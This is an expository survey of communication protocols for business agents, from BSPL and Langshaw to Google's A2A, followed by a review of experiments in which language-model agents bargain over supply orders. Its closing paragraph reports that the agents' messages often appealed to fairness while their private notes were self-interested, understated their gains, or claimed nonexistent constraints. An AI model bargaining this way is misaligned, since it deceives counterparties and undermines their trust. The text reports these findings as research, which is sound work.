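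The ID serves the same purpose as the conversation-id that was missing from Ahn and Lee's messages. BSPL requires every message to carry a key, so an agent cannot leave the ID out. A repeated message adds no new information, so an agent can safely resend one that may have been lost.

Singh lets the designer attach a commitment to a message with a "means" clause, so the offer above could count as the cell plant's promise to deliver. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2019) note in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* that early work on commitments often gave them arbitrary identifiers unconnected to the messages. If each commitment is identified by the protocol's key, a payment for one order of cells can't discharge the promise to pay for another.

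### Haggling over a fixed price

The rule that a parameter can take only one value makes bargaining awkward. If cell plant 03 offers a price of 7,800 under one ID, neither side can change the price under that ID.

Singh addresses this by giving each quote and acceptance its own identifier within the negotiation. The cell plant quotes 30 cells for 7,800, and the module plant replies with a promise to pay 7,500 on delivery. The cell plant then quotes 7,650, and the module plant promises to pay that amount. If each side waits for a matching promise before it acts, the deal goes ahead only at this point. The two sides can haggle for as long as they like, even though the protocol has no counter-offer step.

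However, the earlier promises still hold. The cell plant has now promised 30 cells for 7,800 and 30 cells for 7,650. A buyer that paid both amounts could claim 60 cells from a plant that has 30. The seller therefore needs to give each quote an expiry time or cancel the old one before sending the next.

*Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2026) deals with the related problem of who has the right to set each term. In the Langshaw language, which they first presented in 2024, the designer ranks the parties for each piece of information. In their sample purchase, the buyer ranks first for the item and the seller ranks first for the price. If both name an item at the same moment, the buyer's choice stands. If a buyer tries to accept and a seller tries to quote at the same moment, and each fills in both the item and the price, both attempts fail because each side has set a term on which the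 other ranks higher. Designers can also declare that two actions exclude each other without inventing a shared parameter. A compiler translates the protocol into BSPL and adds the coordination that agents need when messages travel slowly.

### Tools, and agents that use language models

Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, present software that includes Tango, which checks a protocol before anyone builds an agent for it. A protocol passes if no parameter can get two different values and every exchange can reach its end. Tango reduced the twelve sequences of a purchase, the same twelve as in the LCD example, to one representative sequence and finished in about a millisecond. It also caught a faulty version in which both payment and shipment supplied the "paid" parameter.

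Kiko, a second tool, sits between an agent and the network. If cell plant 03 has two offers out and the buyer has accepted one, Kiko gives the plant's agent a list of partly completed forms for the messages it may send now, including a delivery against the accepted offer. The programmer only has to write the code that chooses a form and fills in the blanks. In *Kiko*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2023) prove that such an agent always complies with the protocol and can carry out any exchange the protocol allows. Mandrake helps agents respond when an expected message doesn't arrive. A seller that has shipped its goods but has not been paid can't tell whether the payment is late or the buyer never sent it, so a Mandrake agent might send a reminder every day, up to five times.

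Chopra and his co-authors rate these three tools as stable. Cupid, which turns commitments into database queries, is in beta, and Azorus, which combines commitments with protocols, is in alpha. The software for checking message order is therefore considerably more mature than the software for tracking commitments. *Peach* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026) has since presented a tool for Langshaw agents that works whether the agents send messages or share a memory.

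The toolsuite paper places its own methods in the older AI tradition, which relies on explicit rules, but it also discusses language models. It objects that current frameworks for language model agents mostly arrange them in workflows, fixed graphs of tasks that leave the agents little room to respond to the unexpected. It calls it unfortunate that designers limit capable agents in this way, and describes building agents that can reason about protocols as an open challenge.

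An agent can make its decisions in any way, as long as its messages follow the protocol. A language model could therefore run cell plant 03's agent by picking from Kiko's forms. It could not send a refund for a payment it had never received, whatever the buyer's model wrote to it. It could still offer cells at 26 instead of 260, so the company would need a separate check on the figures. The toolsuite paper reports no trial with a language model, so how well one would choose among the forms is still unknown.

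Formal commitments would be useful even if agents using language models could clarify what a message commits them to by exchanging more messages. The companies would still need a record of the answer that both could consult in a dispute, and a formal commitment is a compact way to write one.

### Agreeing on the promises and keeping the record

Both sides have to attach the same commitments to the same messages. In *Azorus*, Chopra and colleagues show that one protocol can carry two sets of commitments. For example, cell plant 03's offer could commit it to deliver if the buyer pays, or to deliver if the buyer accepts, with payment due only after delivery. Suppose the agent for the buyer, module plant 05, uses the second meaning and the cell plant's agent uses the first. If the buyer accepts and waits for delivery before paying, its agent will see a broken commitment when the cells don't arrive,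 but the seller's agent won't.

Singh replied in 1998 that the best meaning for a message is the one that designers negotiate with each other. Written commitments help because programmers at the two plants can compare them line by line before trading, which they cannot do with agents' beliefs. By 2011, Singh wanted researchers to stop looking for a general-purpose language and instead standardise how each community of users develops its own standard. A newcomer would then have to learn the commitments and vocabulary of every community it joined. The plants would also have to agree whether "delivered" means that the cells have reached the loading dock or have passed inspection.

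Agents that agree on what their messages mean can still fail to complete a deal. If the seller's agent waits for payment and the buyer's agent waits for delivery, both wait forever, although neither has broken a promise. Chopra and his co-authors accept this outcome as a result of the agents' freedom not to act, and suggest that a buyer who trusts the seller, or has little money at stake, can go first. That is reasonable for a small order, but for a large one the companies would probably want a rule about who moves first, which would partly restore a fixed order of messages.

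Azorus keeps no central record of commitments. Each agent works out the state of a commitment from the messages it has sent and received, dated by its own clock, so two agents can disagree. Suppose the cell plant's offer is open for five days, and the module plant sends its payment just before the deadline. If the payment arrives a few hours late, the offer has expired according to the seller's record, but the buyer's record shows that the seller owes 30 cells. The buyer also starts counting the five days later, when it receives the offer. In the Azorus example, payment goes through a bank that notifies only the seller of a transfer, so the buyer cannot tell from its own messages whether the seller now owes the goods.

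A shared record would settle such cases, but both companies would have to trust whoever kept it. In *Tosca*, King, Günay and colleagues (2017) try to avoid needing one by generating protocols whose messages keep the agents' conclusions about commitments aligned. Chopra and his co-authors mention both approaches as possible additions to Azorus.

Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis raise a different objection in the 2011 collection by Chopra and colleagues. They agree that meaning should be social, but doubt that commitments are enough, since agents also communicate to compete and deceive. For example, when cell plant 03 falsely says it can supply no more than 30 cells, it promises no action, and commitments make the claim no easier for the buyer to check. Singh had suggested replacing sincerity with rules about conduct, such as requiring a seller to quote the same price to everyone within a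 given period. Two buyers could catch a seller breaking this rule by comparing quotes, but the rule would not reveal spare capacity.

In the same collection, Frank Dignum warns that flexibility takes computing effort, and asks designers to consider whether their application needs it. The purchase in *Azorus* has only six types of message among a buyer, a seller and a bank, yet it allows 658 sequences. With Kiko's forms, the programmer doesn't have to handle these one by one, and Tango reduces the computation needed for checking, but Chopra and his co-authors concede that the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the size of a protocol. A company that buys the same part on the same terms every month would gain little from this flexibility.

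### Uptake outside research

In 2011, researchers in the field described its impact as "somewhat muted" and said that their community had not grown much. In 2025, Chopra, Christie and Singh were still criticizing popular agent toolkits for relying on message types in the style of KQML and FIPA.

In their most practical reply so far, *Strabo*, Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026) used Langshaw to rewrite the checkout part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard led by Google for AI agents that shop online. They found rules that UCP leaves unstated, including one that a buyer's agent must wait for a reply to each request before sending the next. Otherwise, if a buyer raises an order from 30 to 50 and the request to complete the purchase arrives before the change, the merchant places an order for 30.

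Christie and colleagues then connected their buyer's agent to Google's sample merchant server through a bridge that translates between the two forms, and the agent completed purchases. The agent took 97 lines of code, compared with 915 for Google's sample client. The bridge took another 163. The counts for the agent and bridge exclude the general-purpose library underneath. The researchers describe the test as a demonstration of feasibility, and it covers purchases at a merchant's stated price, with no bargaining. They add that a language model could in principle choose the agent's actions, but the agent in the test was conventional code.

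The bridge does weaken one obstacle to uptake, because a manufacturer could adopt a formal protocol while its suppliers kept using the industry standard. However, the bridge handles only the content and order of messages. Christie and colleagues consider UCP's support for meaning inadequate, and their Langshaw version includes no commitments. Neither version would therefore settle a disagreement between a buyer and a merchant about what a completed checkout obliged them to do.

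## Language models negotiating over A2A and similar protocols

Message types, conversation models and commitments all require designers to decide part of what messages mean before two companies trade. But an agent that runs on a language model can already read a purchase order, a complaint or a contract clause. A standard for such agents may only have to carry messages, identify the agents and track the work, without a fixed list of acts or a shared ontology. Agent2Agent (A2A), the open protocol that Google launched in April 2025, comes close to this minimum.

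### The case for a thin standard

Suppose cell plant 03 has 30 cells ready but has run out of the trays it ships them in. It offers to sell the cells for 250 each instead of 260 if module plant 05's truck brings empty trays. FIPA's propose message can carry this condition only if the companies' ontology has terms for trays, trucks and who returns what. A state machine would need a rule for the offer, and a policy the cell plant wrote for this one occasion might never be useful again. The module plant's language model can read the offer in plain text, check with the warehouse whether the plant has spare trays, and answer.

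Ordinary language also lets agents define their terms as they go. If the module plant's agent is unsure what "capacity" covers, the cell plant's agent can reply that it means panels reserved for this buyer each month, and both can use the word that way from then on. FIPA's not-understood message reports such a mismatch but offers no way to resolve it. Models from different developers also learn from similar text, so they start out with most of the trade vocabulary that an ontology would have to list.

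The history of the older standards partly supports this argument. Yuan and colleagues describe KQML and FIPA ACL as tied to handmade ontologies and often too rigid for open-ended settings, and they list the burden of maintaining ontologies among the obstacles to the frameworks that followed. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, makes the commercial argument in its announcement *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). It reports that engineers in supply chains and financial services found that agents built on different frameworks could not hand work to each other without custom code for each pairing, and that they had to repeat this work for every new vendor.

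Language models can't improvise exactly where to send a message, how to prove their identity or which task a reply belongs to, so A2A standardises these details.

### What A2A defines and what it leaves out

Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, on 23 June 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025; Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*, 2025). *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) wrongly dates this transfer to 2026. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, was released on 12 March 2026, and Kang and Diponegoro analysed 1.0.1, a minor update from May. The project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts, on 17 August 2026.

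Ghumare's (2026) guide for developers, *A2A v1.0*, reduces the protocol to four objects. The first is the *Agent Card*, a file that each agent publishes at a fixed path on its company's website. It gives the agent's name, its skills, the addresses where it accepts messages and the ways to log in. A company may sign the card cryptographically to prove who issued it.

The second object is the message, which has an identifier, a role and one or more parts. Each part holds text, a file, a link or structured data. The role is either "user", for the side that made the request, or "agent", for the side that answers it.

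The third object is the task, a unit of work that the answering agent creates and gives an ID. A task can be submitted or working, and it can pause when the agent needs more input or a login. It ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, after which the answering agent refuses further messages about it. The fourth is the artifact, which holds what the task produced.

Companies can add to these objects through *extensions*. An agent's card lists the extensions the agent supports and can mark one as required. The A2A Project gives the example of a healthcare extension that requires every agent to encrypt patient information and put it in a standard format. An electronics trade group could similarly require a fixed form for offers.

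Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the whole A2A data model, has no type for an offer, a counter-offer or an acceptance, and no field that shows when a company is bound. Agents need an extension to express these. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists negotiation among its goals, but the term there refers to agents agreeing on whether to exchange text, files or structured data. Similarly, "rejected" means that an agent has declined a task, not that it has turned down a price.

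The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data rather than to other agents. Module plant 05's agent might use MCP to look up in the planning system how many cells the plant needs, then use A2A to request them from cell plant 03. Ecma International, an industry standards body, adopted the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) as a standard in December 2025. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, group A2A, MCP and NLIP as lightweight formats that standardise the envelope of a message and leave its meaning to the agents.

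### Buying cells over A2A

In the following version of the LCD purchase, both agents run on language models and use A2A with no extensions. Module plant 05 makes the request, so cell plant 03's agent creates the task.

| Step | What A2A provides | What rests on the models alone |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer finds the supplier | the card, its address and perhaps a signature | whether a skill described as "display glass" includes LCD cells |
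| The buyer asks for more than 40 cells below 280 each, by noon on Friday | delivery of the text and a new task | that this is a call for bids and not an order, the currency, and the effect of the deadline |
| The supplier asks whether 30 would do | a pause for more input | whether 30 is a limit or an opening position |
| The supplier bids 260 | a message or an artifact | whether the bid is firm, and for how long |
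| The buyer answers with 250 and an order for 15 more next month | another message in the same task | whether the bid of 260 still stands |
| The buyer writes "fine, go ahead" | another message | which terms it accepts, and whether the agent may commit the company |
| The supplier closes the task | the state "completed" and an artifact | whether the supplier has completed a quotation, a sale or a delivery |

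The third step improves on FIPA's contract net, in which a supplier cannot ask a question before it bids. In A2A, an agent can ask for clarification before it creates a task, and can pause the task later to ask for more.

The bid is harder to handle. The A2A specification recommends that agents return results as artifacts and use messages for communication. If cell plant 03 treats the bid as the result, it sends an artifact and marks the task completed, and the module plant has to open a second task to negotiate. If it treats the sale as the result, the task stays open after the bid. Both are legitimate, so a program that watches only the task's state can't tell whether a completed task means a finished bid or a finished sale.

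The acceptance message causes the most trouble because the deal depends on it. Under the A2A specification, developers should not rely on messages to deliver critical information. The answering agent also decides which messages to keep in the task's history, unless the companies have agreed otherwise. Here that agent belongs to the seller, so "fine, go ahead" may be missing from the seller's record even though that message created the order. The module plant can keep its own log, but A2A has no rule for which log prevails if the two differ.

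Repeated messages are another risk. If module plant 05 loses its connection just after it accepts, it may send the acceptance again. A2A allows the receiver to detect duplicates by the message's identifier but does not require it, so a cell plant that doesn't check could record two orders for 30 cells. In BSPL, where every message has keys, the repeat would have no effect.

The two sides also have unequal control. Only the answering agent changes the task's state, so the seller decides when the work counts as completed or failed. The buyer can ask to cancel, but the specification doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will succeed and has no rule about who pays for half-finished cells. A cell plant can offer its spare cells unprompted only if the module plant also runs an agent that accepts requests.

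### Against FIPA ACL

FIPA ACL and A2A both let independently built programs exchange messages, but they standardise different things.

| | FIPA ACL | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of message | one of 22 standard types, or a type the agents define | only the sender's role |
| Meaning of the type | formal conditions on beliefs and intentions | none |
| Vocabulary | a field that names the ontology | none, unless an extension sets one |
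| Order of messages | a library of optional protocols | any order until the task ends |
| Deadline for a reply | a field of its own | only in the content |
| Discovery | a directory, in systems such as Ahn and Lee's | a card at a fixed web path, or a registry |

The difference in meaning is smaller in practice than in the table, because outsiders could never check FIPA's conditions on belief and most programmers probably went by the ordinary sense of the words anyway. However, FIPA's accept-proposal lets a program, and later an auditor, identify which message closed the deal. In A2A, they have to interpret the conversation to find that message, and two models may pick different sentences.

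A2A sets almost no rules for the order of messages. Module plant 05 can reply to a bid with a counter-offer, a question or a request for trays. It could also accept a bid that the supplier withdrew an hour earlier, and the supplier's model would have to detect the error.

A2A is clearly stronger on discovery, at least for a buyer that already knows which company it wants, because any agent can read cell plant 11's card without joining a particular marketplace. Finding unknown suppliers requires a registry, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) still lists the consolidation of registry efforts as future work. A signed card proves only who published it, so the buyer learns that the agent belongs to cell plant 11 but not whether it has authority to sell 10,000 cells.

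### What critics found in the specifications

The Linux Foundation claims in its announcement that A2A provides "a common semantic model". In the same announcement, Luca Muscariello of Cisco, a co-author of the paper by Fleming and colleagues, calls A2A "the syntactic layer" and sees room to build richer semantics on it. Most published critics of A2A agree with Muscariello.

Yuan and colleagues evaluated 18 protocols by comparing each one with human communication. They distinguish three layers. The communication layer gets a signal across, the syntactic layer gives it a shared structure, and the semantic layer makes sure both sides mean the same thing. They took the semantic layer from linguistics, which describes how people ask, confirm and correct until they understand each other. The weak support they found for clarifying meaning is a shortcoming in this layer.

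The finding comes from reading specifications, so it doesn't measure how often agents actually misunderstand each other. It is also a little unfair to A2A, which lets agents ask clarifying questions but doesn't require them to ask or to confirm the answers. Yuan and colleagues are more persuasive on cost, because developers make up for what the protocol lacks with prompts and wrapper code that other companies can't see and somebody has to maintain. A buyer that writes such code for each supplier is again integrating with suppliers one at a time, which A2A was meant to make unnecessary.

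Kang and Diponegoro drew on organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems, and corporate and legal standards to define six requirements for agents that make decisions as a group: membership, deliberation, voting, preserving dissent, escalation to a human, and audit. They then rated five protocols on each requirement as supported, partial or absent, counting only what the specification itself contains, since almost any protocol can carry a vote as plain text. None of the five specified voting, preserving dissent or escalation to a human. A2A partially supported membership and lacked the other five requirements.

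Two plants negotiating over cells need escalation and audit, but not voting. Module plant 05 might want every order above 5,000 to go to a manager, and both plants would want a record that neither can alter afterwards. According to Kang and Diponegoro, A2A supports neither escalation nor audit. An official tracing extension gives related messages a common identifier but does not protect them from changes. Kang and Diponegoro think extensions could fill all six gaps, but nobody had proposed one for this purpose when they wrote.

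Kang and Diponegoro also say that IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) had typed messages to propose, accept, reject and counter. If they are right, ACP was the closest of the new protocols to FIPA ACL. ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, but version 1.0 of A2A has no such message types.

Fleming and colleagues go further than the other critics by proposing a remedy, which is to add two new layers on top of the web's existing protocols. The lower layer would standardise message types again, including propose, accept, reject and counter-propose. They present it mainly as a generalisation of what A2A already does, and their sample A2A message has a performative field. Actual A2A messages have no such field, so this layer would change more than they suggest.

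The upper layer deals with vocabulary. Before they trade, two agents name the vocabularies they support, choose one and lock it for the rest of the conversation. In the paper's example, they choose one for supply chains. Software then checks each message against the vocabulary before the model reads it, and sends a formal query about anything missing or ambiguous. This handshake goes beyond FIPA's ontology field, which could only name a vocabulary, but somebody still has to write the supply chain vocabulary, and both companies have to adopt it.

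### Asking when unsure

One reply to these critics is that a capable model can ask questions. For example, module plant 05's agent could ask cell plant 11 whether its deposit was refundable. A2A lets agents ask such questions.

Fleming and colleagues tested this reply in experiments that they added to their paper in 2026. One set of requests contains general-knowledge questions, many with more than one valid reading, and the other contains flight bookings, some of which leave the airline open. In one condition the model had to guess, and in another it could choose to ask questions in plain language. In the third it used a schema, a list of the required details and their possible values, which triggered a question for each unresolved detail. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ambiguous requests.

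| Requests | Model | Guessing | Free to ask | With the schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Claude Sonnet | 35 | 44 | 52 |
| Questions | Gemma | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| Flights | Claude Sonnet | 0 | 67 | 72 |
| Flights | Gemma | 16 | 75 | 88 |

On the flights, plain asking brought most of the gain. On the questions, it brought about half of the gain for Claude Sonnet and less than a quarter for Gemma, a weaker model. Claude Sonnet averaged 1.10 runs per ambiguous question. A clarifying question takes at least one extra run, so it can have asked for clarification on at most one question in ten. This suggests that plain asking helped less on the questions because the model usually did not detect the ambiguity.

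Fleming and colleagues then removed the list of possible values from the schema and ran Claude Sonnet again. Its score on the flights stayed at 72%, but its score on a sample of the questions fell from 51% to 35%, almost the level of guessing. A model may need a list of possible readings to detect that a question has two, though it can detect that a booking lacks an airline without such help.

Both kinds of gap occur in the LCD purchase. The missing currency in module plant 05's call is like the missing airline, and a good model would probably ask about it. "Capacity" is like the question with two readings. A model that takes it to mean monthly output won't notice anything missing, so it has no reason to ask. The risk of such misreadings is a better argument for a shared vocabulary than the old one that programs can't read plain text, because it applies even to agents that read very well.

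Only 57 of the flight requests in the experiments were ambiguous, each test ran once, and later models may notice more ambiguities. The program that answered the clarifying questions was always right, which probably made both methods of asking look better than they are. Cell plant 03, by contrast, may prefer to keep its capacity vague, and no schema can make it answer candidly. Even a clear answer does not bind anyone, so a buyer that asks every sensible question still needs to know which of the supplier's answers are part of the deal.

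### Putting binding offers back

Several protocols from 2025 and 2026 add some of what A2A leaves out, and the most widely backed come from online shopping. One of these is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an A2A extension that Google and PayPal are developing. According to AP2, existing payment systems are designed for purchases started by a human, so they can't verify that an agent may spend someone's money, and it is unclear who is liable if an agent pays without permission. AP2 requires agents that use the extension to state their role in their Agent Card, and signed mandates give the seller cryptographic evidence that the user consented to the purchase. With AP2, cell plant 03 could demand proof that somebody at the module plant had approved a payment of 7,800.

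Two other protocols cover the shopping itself. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* describes the Universal Commerce Protocol as a shared way for merchants and agents to discover what each side supports, including access to a current catalogue. Christie and colleagues rewrote this protocol's checkout. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in 2025, let an agent complete a purchase inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI narrowed it to product discovery in March 2026. Both protocols start from a shop's catalogue, whereas the two plants have to agree on price, quantity and dates before there is anything to pay for.

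*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes message forms for that stage, to be sent inside ordinary A2A tasks. An offer must include its turn number, the proposed terms and the turn at which talks end. An acceptance must refer to the offer it accepts, which would remove the doubt about "fine, go ahead". An agent that makes its terms worse for itself twice in a row must give a reason, which might stop a model from repeatedly conceding without one.

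Another rule, as written, leaves the agents no room to disagree and so nothing to negotiate. Each agent states the share of every issue that it claims for itself, and the latest claims of the two sides may not add up to more than 1. If the seller claims 0.7 of the gains, a reply of 0.6 from the buyer is invalid because the total is 1.3. The buyer can claim at most 0.3, which the seller has already left it. The designers presumably meant that the shares within one proposal may not add up to more than 1. A formal check of the kind that Cost and colleagues recommended for Petri nets might have caught the mistake.

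*LLM-X* (2026) describes an exchange for language model agents that uses the contract net and alternating offers over its own message system. Every offer has fields for its terms, validity period and acceptance conditions, and a gateway checks that each counter-proposal has the required form and meets the deadline. The validity period determines whether a bid of 260 still stands after a counter-offer of 250, which A2A leaves to the models. The buyer can set its agent to take the first valid bid, wait for a fixed time or wait for every supplier.

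*Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) comes closest to settling when a company is bound. An agent with a business goal invites others, and each may join, decline, suggest another authorised partner or ask for clarification without committing anyone. The agents then disclose information and negotiate a candidate agreement, which must pass checks on behalf of each enterprise. Only specific entries in the record create obligations. If the talks fail, nobody owes anything under the proposed contract, but obligations from earlier agreements remain. A second procedure replaces an agreement with a new version, for example if a buyer needed 50 cells instead of 30.

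Under such a scheme, the models could discuss trays, trucks and next month's cells in any words, and "fine, go ahead" would count only as talk until both companies had approved the terms and activated the contract. The proposal dates from November 2026, and the two plants would first have to adopt the same scheme. Liang and Xu used a simpler version of this division in their bargaining experiment, where agents could write freely to each other but had to put each offer's quantity and payment into fixed fields.

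## Whether free conversation produces better deals than structured offers

Quantity and payment had their own fields, so Liang and Xu could rerun the same negotiations without the agents' free messages and compare the deals. They did this with nine language models.

People who favour free conversation expect more deals and larger gains, because an agent can explain why it turned an offer down, ask what the other side needs, and raise a term that no form includes, such as cell plant 03's empty trays. People who favour structured offers expect fewer mistakes, because a program can check a number in a field before anyone accepts it. An agent that sends only numbers also has fewer ways to give away a secret or mislead its partner. Conversation may instead affect only how the gains are divided. A good test therefore has to count the deals and how many of them lose money, and measure both the total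 gain and its division.

Experiments with people suggest that what bargainers say to each other matters. Liang and Xu cite two studies. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019) found that the text of unstructured bargaining helps predict its outcome, and Haruvy, Katok and Pavlov (2020) found that the bargaining procedure affects both the total gain and how it is divided.

### A negotiation with a known best outcome

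In Liang and Xu's game, a buyer orders goods from a seller and resells them to consumers at $60 each. The seller makes them for $30 each. They bargain over a quantity and a single payment for the whole order. The buyer knows whether to expect high demand, averaging 80 units, or low demand, averaging 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing deals for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything if they fail to agree.

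*First-best surplus* is the largest total gain the two companies could make together, however they divide it. Suppose the buyer has low demand. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells to consumers for $60, so an extra unit is worth making if the chance of selling it is at least one half. That chance is exactly one half for the 40th unit, so the best order is 40. Demand varies around its average, so the buyer can expect to sell about 36 of the 40, which brings in $2,161. Making the order costs $1,200, leaving $961 to share. The table compares three possible deals.

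| Deal | Expected revenue | Cost | Total gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units for $1,600 | $2,161 | $1,200 | $961 | $561 | $400 |
| 40 units for $1,700 | $2,161 | $1,200 | $961 | $461 | $500 |
| 30 units for $1,300 | $1,750 | $900 | $850 | $450 | $400 |

A higher payment moves money from the buyer to the seller but leaves their combined surplus at $961. Ordering too little reduces it to $850, or 88% of the first-best surplus. Liang and Xu call this percentage the deal's efficiency.

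Each side also has a discount factor, which makes later deals worth less to it. With a factor of 0.9, a gain keeps 90% of its value in round 2 and 81% in round 3, so a total of $961 agreed in round 3 is worth $778. With a factor of 0.4, a gain in round 3 keeps 16% of its value.

Liang and Xu compare the models using a *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing its own, and each side revises its beliefs about the other according to the offers it sees. They take the game and much of the solution from a 2015 model by Feng, Lai and Lu. If both discount factors are 0.9 and the low-demand buyer makes the first offer, in equilibrium it offers $1,655 for 40 units, which gives the seller a gain of $455. The seller accepts at once because refusing and making the next offer would gain it $506 in round 2, which is worth the same $455 (0.9 × $506)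 in round 1.

A seller that makes the first offer does not know which kind of buyer it faces. In equilibrium, a high-demand buyer accepts the offer in round 1 and a low-demand buyer replies with a counter-offer, which the seller accepts in round 2. Negotiations therefore take 1.5 rounds on average when the seller opens and one round when the buyer opens, and the benchmark for the whole experiment is 1.25. Feng and his co-authors solved only the version in which the seller opens. Liang and Xu solved the version in which the buyer opens and showed that their solution is an equilibrium, but did not show that it is the only one.

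### How nine models bargained

Liang and Xu told the agents all the numbers and rules of the game but not the equilibrium strategy. They tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, one at each of three capability levels. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. Another 7,680 negotiations paired different models or varied the conditions. The table gives the results of the main experiment.

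| Models | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average rounds | Efficiency | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | none |

The models closed nearly every deal and captured most of the available gain, but they took more than twice as many rounds as the benchmark. One reason is that sellers' opening offers averaged 60.5 units, roughly halfway between the 40 and 80 that would suit the two kinds of buyer, so they usually suited neither. When buyers opened, they asked for about the right quantity and then haggled over the price.

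Liang and Xu calculate that the models lost 21–34% of first-best surplus to delay, depending on the discount factors. The loss depends heavily on the rule that every extra round makes a deal less valuable. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, so a real manufacturer would not lose a tenth of its profit by haggling for one more round. Liang and Xu describe the measure as a stress test rather than an estimate of what delay costs a company. In 540 further negotiations, they removed the discount factors from the instructions. The agents then took 4.02 rounds instead of 3.39, and efficiency stayed at about 95%.

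The loss-making deals are more worrying because they would cost a company money. Two older models accounted for nearly all of them. GPT-4o-mini lost money on 36.2% of its deals and Qwen2.5-14B on 20.0%. These were the only two models tested that did not reason step by step before answering. Google's baseline model, which did reason this way, made loss-making deals 2.9% of the time.

The agents sounded confident as they made these mistakes. One seller offered 45 units for $900, although they cost $1,350 to make, and told the buyer that this price "respects your budget while also ensuring I cover my costs". A low-demand buyer proposed paying $2,400 for 40 units from which it could expect $2,161 in revenue, and recorded this in its private notes as a small profit. A program that compared each payment with cost and expected revenue would easily have caught both errors because the figures were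 in fixed fields.

Fields do not prevent every misunderstanding, though. In four contracts, GPT-4o-mini entered the unit price in the total payment field, and Liang and Xu had to correct the figures.

When each model bargained with its own copy, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Their share was highest with Qwen3-Max, at 91%.

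A high buyer's share in these pairings can mean a strong buyer or a weak seller, and the pairings between providers suggest that Qwen3-Max was mostly a weak seller. It kept only 21% of the gain when it sold to Gemini-3-Pro. When it bought from Gemini-3-Pro, it got 61%, which is good but far from 91%. When models from different providers swapped roles, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model did better in either role. GPT-5.2 earned $931 a deal when selling to GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2.

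The discount factors accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental conditions caused in how the models divided the gain. But the models adjusted to these factors less than the theory predicts, so their splits were closer to even. When the seller was patient (0.9) and the buyer was not (0.4), the buyer received 40% of the gain, compared with about 13% in the benchmark. In the opposite case, the buyer received 71%, compared with about 91% in the benchmark.

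### The same bargaining without words

Liang and Xu then repeated all 2,160 negotiations of the main experiment without messages, so that an agent could only send a quantity and a payment, accept or reject. Conversation helped a little. With messages, the agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, compared with 96.4% without them. They also took fewer rounds (2.98 compared with 3.15) and had a higher efficiency (95.4% compared with 92.8%).

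| Model | Efficiency with messages | Efficiency with fields only | Buyer's share with messages | Buyer's share with fields only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.2% | 97.0% | 37.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.0% | 92.9% | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.6% | 74.7% | 39.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 99.8% | 100.0% | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 99.1% | 98.9% | 51.4% | 45.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 98.7% | 97.1% | 44.3% | 41.7% |
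| Qwen3-Max | 98.7% | 97.9% | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.1% | 85.7% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.8% | 91.4% | 52.7% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B each lost about ten points of efficiency without messages, and together they account for almost nine tenths of the average loss. The other seven models lost less than half a point on average, and the three flagships fell from 98.9% to 98.3%. A company that uses a strong model would therefore gain little from conversation in this game. A weak model may gain more, perhaps because writing to its partner helps it work out the problem, but Liang and Xu did not test why.

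Removing messages also changed who gained. Buyers did better without messages when the agents ran on GPT-5-mini or GPT-4o-mini, and worse when they ran on Gemini-3-Flash or Gemini-3-Pro. Liang and Xu describe this as a difference between providers, but GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Flash and all three Qwen models showed no detectable change. With nine models tested, a shift like Gemini-3-Pro's (p = 0.033) could also easily turn up by chance. The differences between providers largely remained without messages. Qwen3-Max buyers still got 91%, so their advantage does not come from talking well.

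The messages were not very candid. Liang and Xu had another language model compare the agents' messages with their private notes. It judged that in 56.5% of turns, an agent appealed to fairness while considering only its own interest in its notes. In 14.1% of turns, an agent played down how much it stood to gain, and in 9.4% it claimed a constraint that did not exist. No person checked these labels, and Liang and Xu treat them as exploratory.

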